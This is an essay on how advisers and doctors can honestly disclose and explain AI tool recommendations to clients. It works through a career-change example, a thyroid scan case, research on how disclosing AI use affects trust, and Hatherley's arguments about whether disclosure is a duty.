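Built-in values can be hard to spot. Hatherley describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured treatments likely to lengthen a patient's life over those likely to preserve its quality. Another system, DreaMed Advisor Pro, recommends insulin doses that keep blood sugar under control, although some patients would accept looser control to avoid dangerous lows. Hatherley thinks such values do little harm if the doctor knows about them and discusses the options with the patient. That seems right, but the doctor then has to find out what the system is designed to achieve before using it.

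Under the first test, Lena's adviser should disregard the 90 but still tell her about it, because nursing would not have come up without the tool.

### The conversation in order

1. Say that an AI system played a part. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* points out that patients may not think to ask, so an adviser who waits for the question may never hear it.
2. Say what the tool recommended, including the scale it uses. Otherwise the client may take a score of 90 for a 90% chance of success.
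3. Say what is known about how it got there, and what isn't. Clients will assume that a list of reasons is complete unless someone tells them otherwise.
4. Give personal reasons for agreeing or disagreeing, and label them as personal. The client can question these, and the adviser has to answer for them.
5. Ask what the tool and the adviser may have missed. "Any questions?" is easy to answer with a polite no. "Is there anything about your health that would make this job hard?" is more likely to bring up a bad back.
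6. Offer a second opinion from a named person. That person should form a view before seeing the score, or the same score may sway both advisers.
7. Write down the tool's version, the answers entered, the result, the adviser's reasons and the client's objections. The company may update the tool, and then nobody will be able to reproduce the score.

### Two answers to Lena

Lena asks why the adviser is suggesting nursing. The left column of each table gives a complete answer. The first is friendly, confident and misleading:

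| What the adviser says | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Our system looked at your whole profile, and nursing is an excellent match." | The tool had three yes-or-no answers. |
| "It picked up on how warm and patient you are." | No question covered warmth or patience, so the adviser has made up a cause. |
| "It's 90% accurate, so you can rely on it." | The figure is true of all clients together, but the tool was right about only 52% of career changers. |
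| "And hospitals are short of staff, which is why nursing came out on top." | The shortage may be a good reason to consider nursing, but the tool had no information about vacancies. |

Lena would get four arguments for nursing and nothing to object to. She would have no reason to mention her back, because the system has supposedly considered everything.

The second answer is a little longer:

| What the adviser says | Why it is sound |
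|---|---|
| "I used an AI program for part of this." | Lena learns about the program before she hears its advice. |
| "It scored nursing at 90 out of 100, and it recommends anything from 60 up." | She gets the result and the scale, without praise. |
| "It only had your science grades, your care experience and the fact that you live near a training hospital." | She can correct a wrong entry and notice what is missing. |
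| "When I took out the care experience, the score fell to 30, and without the science grades it fell to 50, but I don't know why the program works that way." | The adviser reports tests that anyone can repeat, and admits what they don't show. |
| "It was right about only half the people who changed career in their thirties, so I'm not relying on it." | The figure is for people like her, and the adviser acts on it. |
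| "I'd still look into nursing, because you've kept up your volunteering and you tell me you enjoy it." | This is the adviser's own reason, and it would hold if the program didn't exist. |
| "I'm worried about your back, though, which the program never asked about." | She hears a reason against the advice. |
| "What else have we missed?" | The question assumes that something is missing, so it is easier to answer. |
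| "If you'd like another opinion, my colleague can see you on Thursday, and I won't mention the score first." | The offer is specific, and the second opinion will be independent. |

The second answer gives Lena enough information to take a sensible next step, such as asking an occupational health nurse about lifting before she applies for a course, even though it doesn't explain the model any better than the company can.

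### A scan with no usable reasons

An imaging tool marks a lump in a patient's thyroid as suspicious. Its heat map colours the whole lump, so the doctor can't see from it why the tool did so. The patient has a high body mass index, and *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* warns that tools can perform worse for such patients, for children and for people with darker skin if the training data contained too few of them.

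"The computer saw an irregular texture" would be a poor answer, because the doctor doesn't know whether texture affected the result. A better answer would be: "An AI program flagged this lump, and we don't know why. Its makers tested it on few people of your build. I looked at the scan before I saw the result, and I thought the lump was probably harmless. We'll learn more from a needle sample than from the program or my reading, and you can also ask another radiologist to read the scan."

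If the doctor had looked at the program's result first, the sentence about looking at the scan beforehand would be a lie, and the doctor would have to leave it out.

### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Passing off a plausible story as the cause | The reason mentions something the tool never received, or nobody has tested it by changing that fact | Test the reason, or present it as a personal opinion |
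| Quoting a flattering accuracy figure | Nobody can say which people it covers | Give the figure for people like the client, or admit there isn't one |
| Hiding behind the tool | "The system recommends it" is the adviser's only reason | Find independent grounds or drop the advice |
| Claiming to have agreed independently | The notes contain no opinion dated before the score | Write the opinion down first |
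| Disclosing in name only | A form mentions "digital tools", and the client can't say what the tool contributed | Say it aloud, about this recommendation |
| Ignoring objections | The client raised a problem, and neither the advice nor the notes changed | Record the objection and reply to it |

### Does admitting AI use cost trust?

Advisers have some reason to fear that this much honesty will put clients off. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments, in all of which participants put less trust in people or firms that disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Gentler wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the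 output, didn't prevent the drop. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology.

Trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use. If disclosure lowers trust by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 40, an adviser who stays silent loses less trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below one half. Lena could find out just by requesting her scores under her right of access.

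Doctors face a similar penalty. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 US adults saw invented advertisements for family doctors. On a five-point scale, their willingness to book an appointment was 3.61 when the advertisement didn't mention AI and 3.15 to 3.32 when it did, even if the doctor used AI only for administration. A later experiment with 1,030 people, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), compared doctors who said they used AI with doctors who said they never did. Participants rated the AI users as less warm and less competent, and were more likely to want a second opinion. Most of these effects were stronger among people under 45. But people have little else to judge by in an advertisement, whereas Lena knows her adviser and can ask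 questions. "We never use AI" may also have worked as a selling point.

How a professional uses AI can also affect the client's trust. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which members of the German public imagined visits to an eye doctor. In the first, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features in an image, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In the second, this gap appeared when the doctor looked at the image and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor first formed an independent opinion. So writing down an opinion first may protect the client's trust as well as the adviser's judgement.

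In the experiment closest to Lena's situation, an AI system's involvement made no significant difference to people's trust in an adviser. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI system then corrected the mistake. Participants did trust advisers less when they made mistakes. With only about 26 people in each version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the AI. The setup also differed from Lena's, because the AI checked the adviser's work, whereas Lena's tool suggested nursing in the first place. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), a medical follow-up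 with 166 people, found that participants rated an ultrasound technician as more expert when an AI system automatically monitored the scan than when the technician worked without AI or had to ask for its help.

Other research with patients is also more encouraging. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, most participants in discussions about heart care said that AI use wouldn't change their opinion of their doctor, and some saw it as a sign of keeping up to date. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* found that disclosure did not greatly reduce satisfaction with messages that AI had helped to write. People preferred the shortest notice, which said only that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". That is enough for a routine message,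 but Lena would learn almost nothing about her 90 from it.

A loss of trust isn't always bad. If Lena trusts the 90 less after hearing that the tool was right about only half the people like her, she has understood the evidence. The experiments mostly measured how much people trusted the advice, not whether it deserved their trust.

### What people want to hear

Most people want to know when AI is involved. In *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a survey of 2,021 US adults, 62.7% said it was "very true" that being notified about AI in their care was important to them, and only 4.8% said it wasn't important. But *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) found that participants who considered disclosure important still trusted a text less if they learned that AI had helped to write it, which gives people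 a reason not to disclose that they used AI.

Professionals may also wrongly assume that clients already know AI was used. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied freelancers and the clients who hire them in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*. The freelancers most commonly disclosed AI use only when asked, and nearly two-thirds believed clients could usually spot it. The clients were much less sure they could, and preferred to be told without having to ask.

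*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) tested how 340 US patients responded to different labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Patients were more willing to trust and accept the app if the label reported high accuracy, a doctor's oversight, regulatory approval or an improvement on usual care. Details about data privacy and safety management mattered less. An adviser can therefore reasonably start with the tool's record and their own role in checking it. Mentioning regulatory approval needs more care, because it may reassure a client even if the regulator saw few cases like theirs.

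Some people want to hear less. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose choice of tools doesn't concern the customer. Another wanted to know whether an opinion was entirely the doctor's own. An adviser can satisfy both by mentioning the AI in one sentence and offering to say more.

### Must an adviser always disclose it?

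Writers on medical ethics mostly hold that doctors must tell patients when they use such systems. Hatherley rejects this as a general duty. He asks only whether a doctor who says nothing does something wrong, so he could still agree that telling patients is often wise. He replies to four arguments:

- Risk: AI systems can be biased or fail in new settings, so patients should know. Hatherley answers that if a system is unsafe for a patient, the hospital should limit its role or not use it. Asking the patient to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the hospital.
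- Rights: patients can't refuse AI if they don't know about it. Hatherley thinks a right to refuse any use of AI would be far too broad, and could force hospitals to maintain two sets of equipment.
- Materiality: many patients would choose differently if they knew. Hatherley replies that doctors don't list the lectures, journals and past cases that influence them. He adds that patients' reactions can't decide what a doctor must reveal, or gay doctors in a homophobic society would have to disclose their sexuality.
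- Autonomy: hidden values and missing reasons prevent patients and doctors from deciding together. Hatherley says disclosure wouldn't fix this, because the doctor could still say only that the AI recommended it.

Hatherley mainly worries that hospitals and developers will use disclosure to escape blame for bad systems. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, similarly argue for separating respect for patients' choices from the duties to treat them well and fairly. A focus group participant in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* raised a practical objection, asking whether surgeons would also need permission for each type of suture.

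Critics have answered some of this. *Materiality and practicality* agrees that disclosure shouldn't be mandatory, at least not upfront, but disputes part of Hatherley's reasoning. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* argues that honesty can require disclosure even if most patients wouldn't care, because it may matter to the patient being treated. Ellertson and Sharp (2025), in *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, warn that patients may see secrecy as disrespectful or self-interested.

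Hatherley's reply on materiality is also weaker now. He wrote that there was no evidence of people avoiding professionals who use algorithms, as opposed to the algorithms themselves, but the experiments with doctors' advertisements now provide some. His example of gay doctors still shows that patients' reactions alone can't settle the matter. But unlike a doctor's sexuality, a tool's record with similar patients bears on the quality of the advice. The comparison with lectures and journals works when the tool is one influence among many, but not when the advice would have been different without it.

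*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* sensibly proposes telling patients about AI that meaningfully influences a diagnosis, a treatment choice or counselling, but not about every background program. The law sometimes requires more. According to the review, Italy requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, and since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required it when a patient deals directly with an AI system.

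Where the law leaves the choice open, advisers can ask whether they would have given the same advice, with the same confidence, without the tool. If not, they should tell the client about the tool without being asked. Whenever a client does ask, they should answer truthfully. Lena's adviser clearly has to tell her, since nobody had thought of nursing until a tool suggested it. But Hatherley's warning also applies here, because telling Lena about the tool doesn't make it acceptable to rely on one that is wrong about half the people like her.
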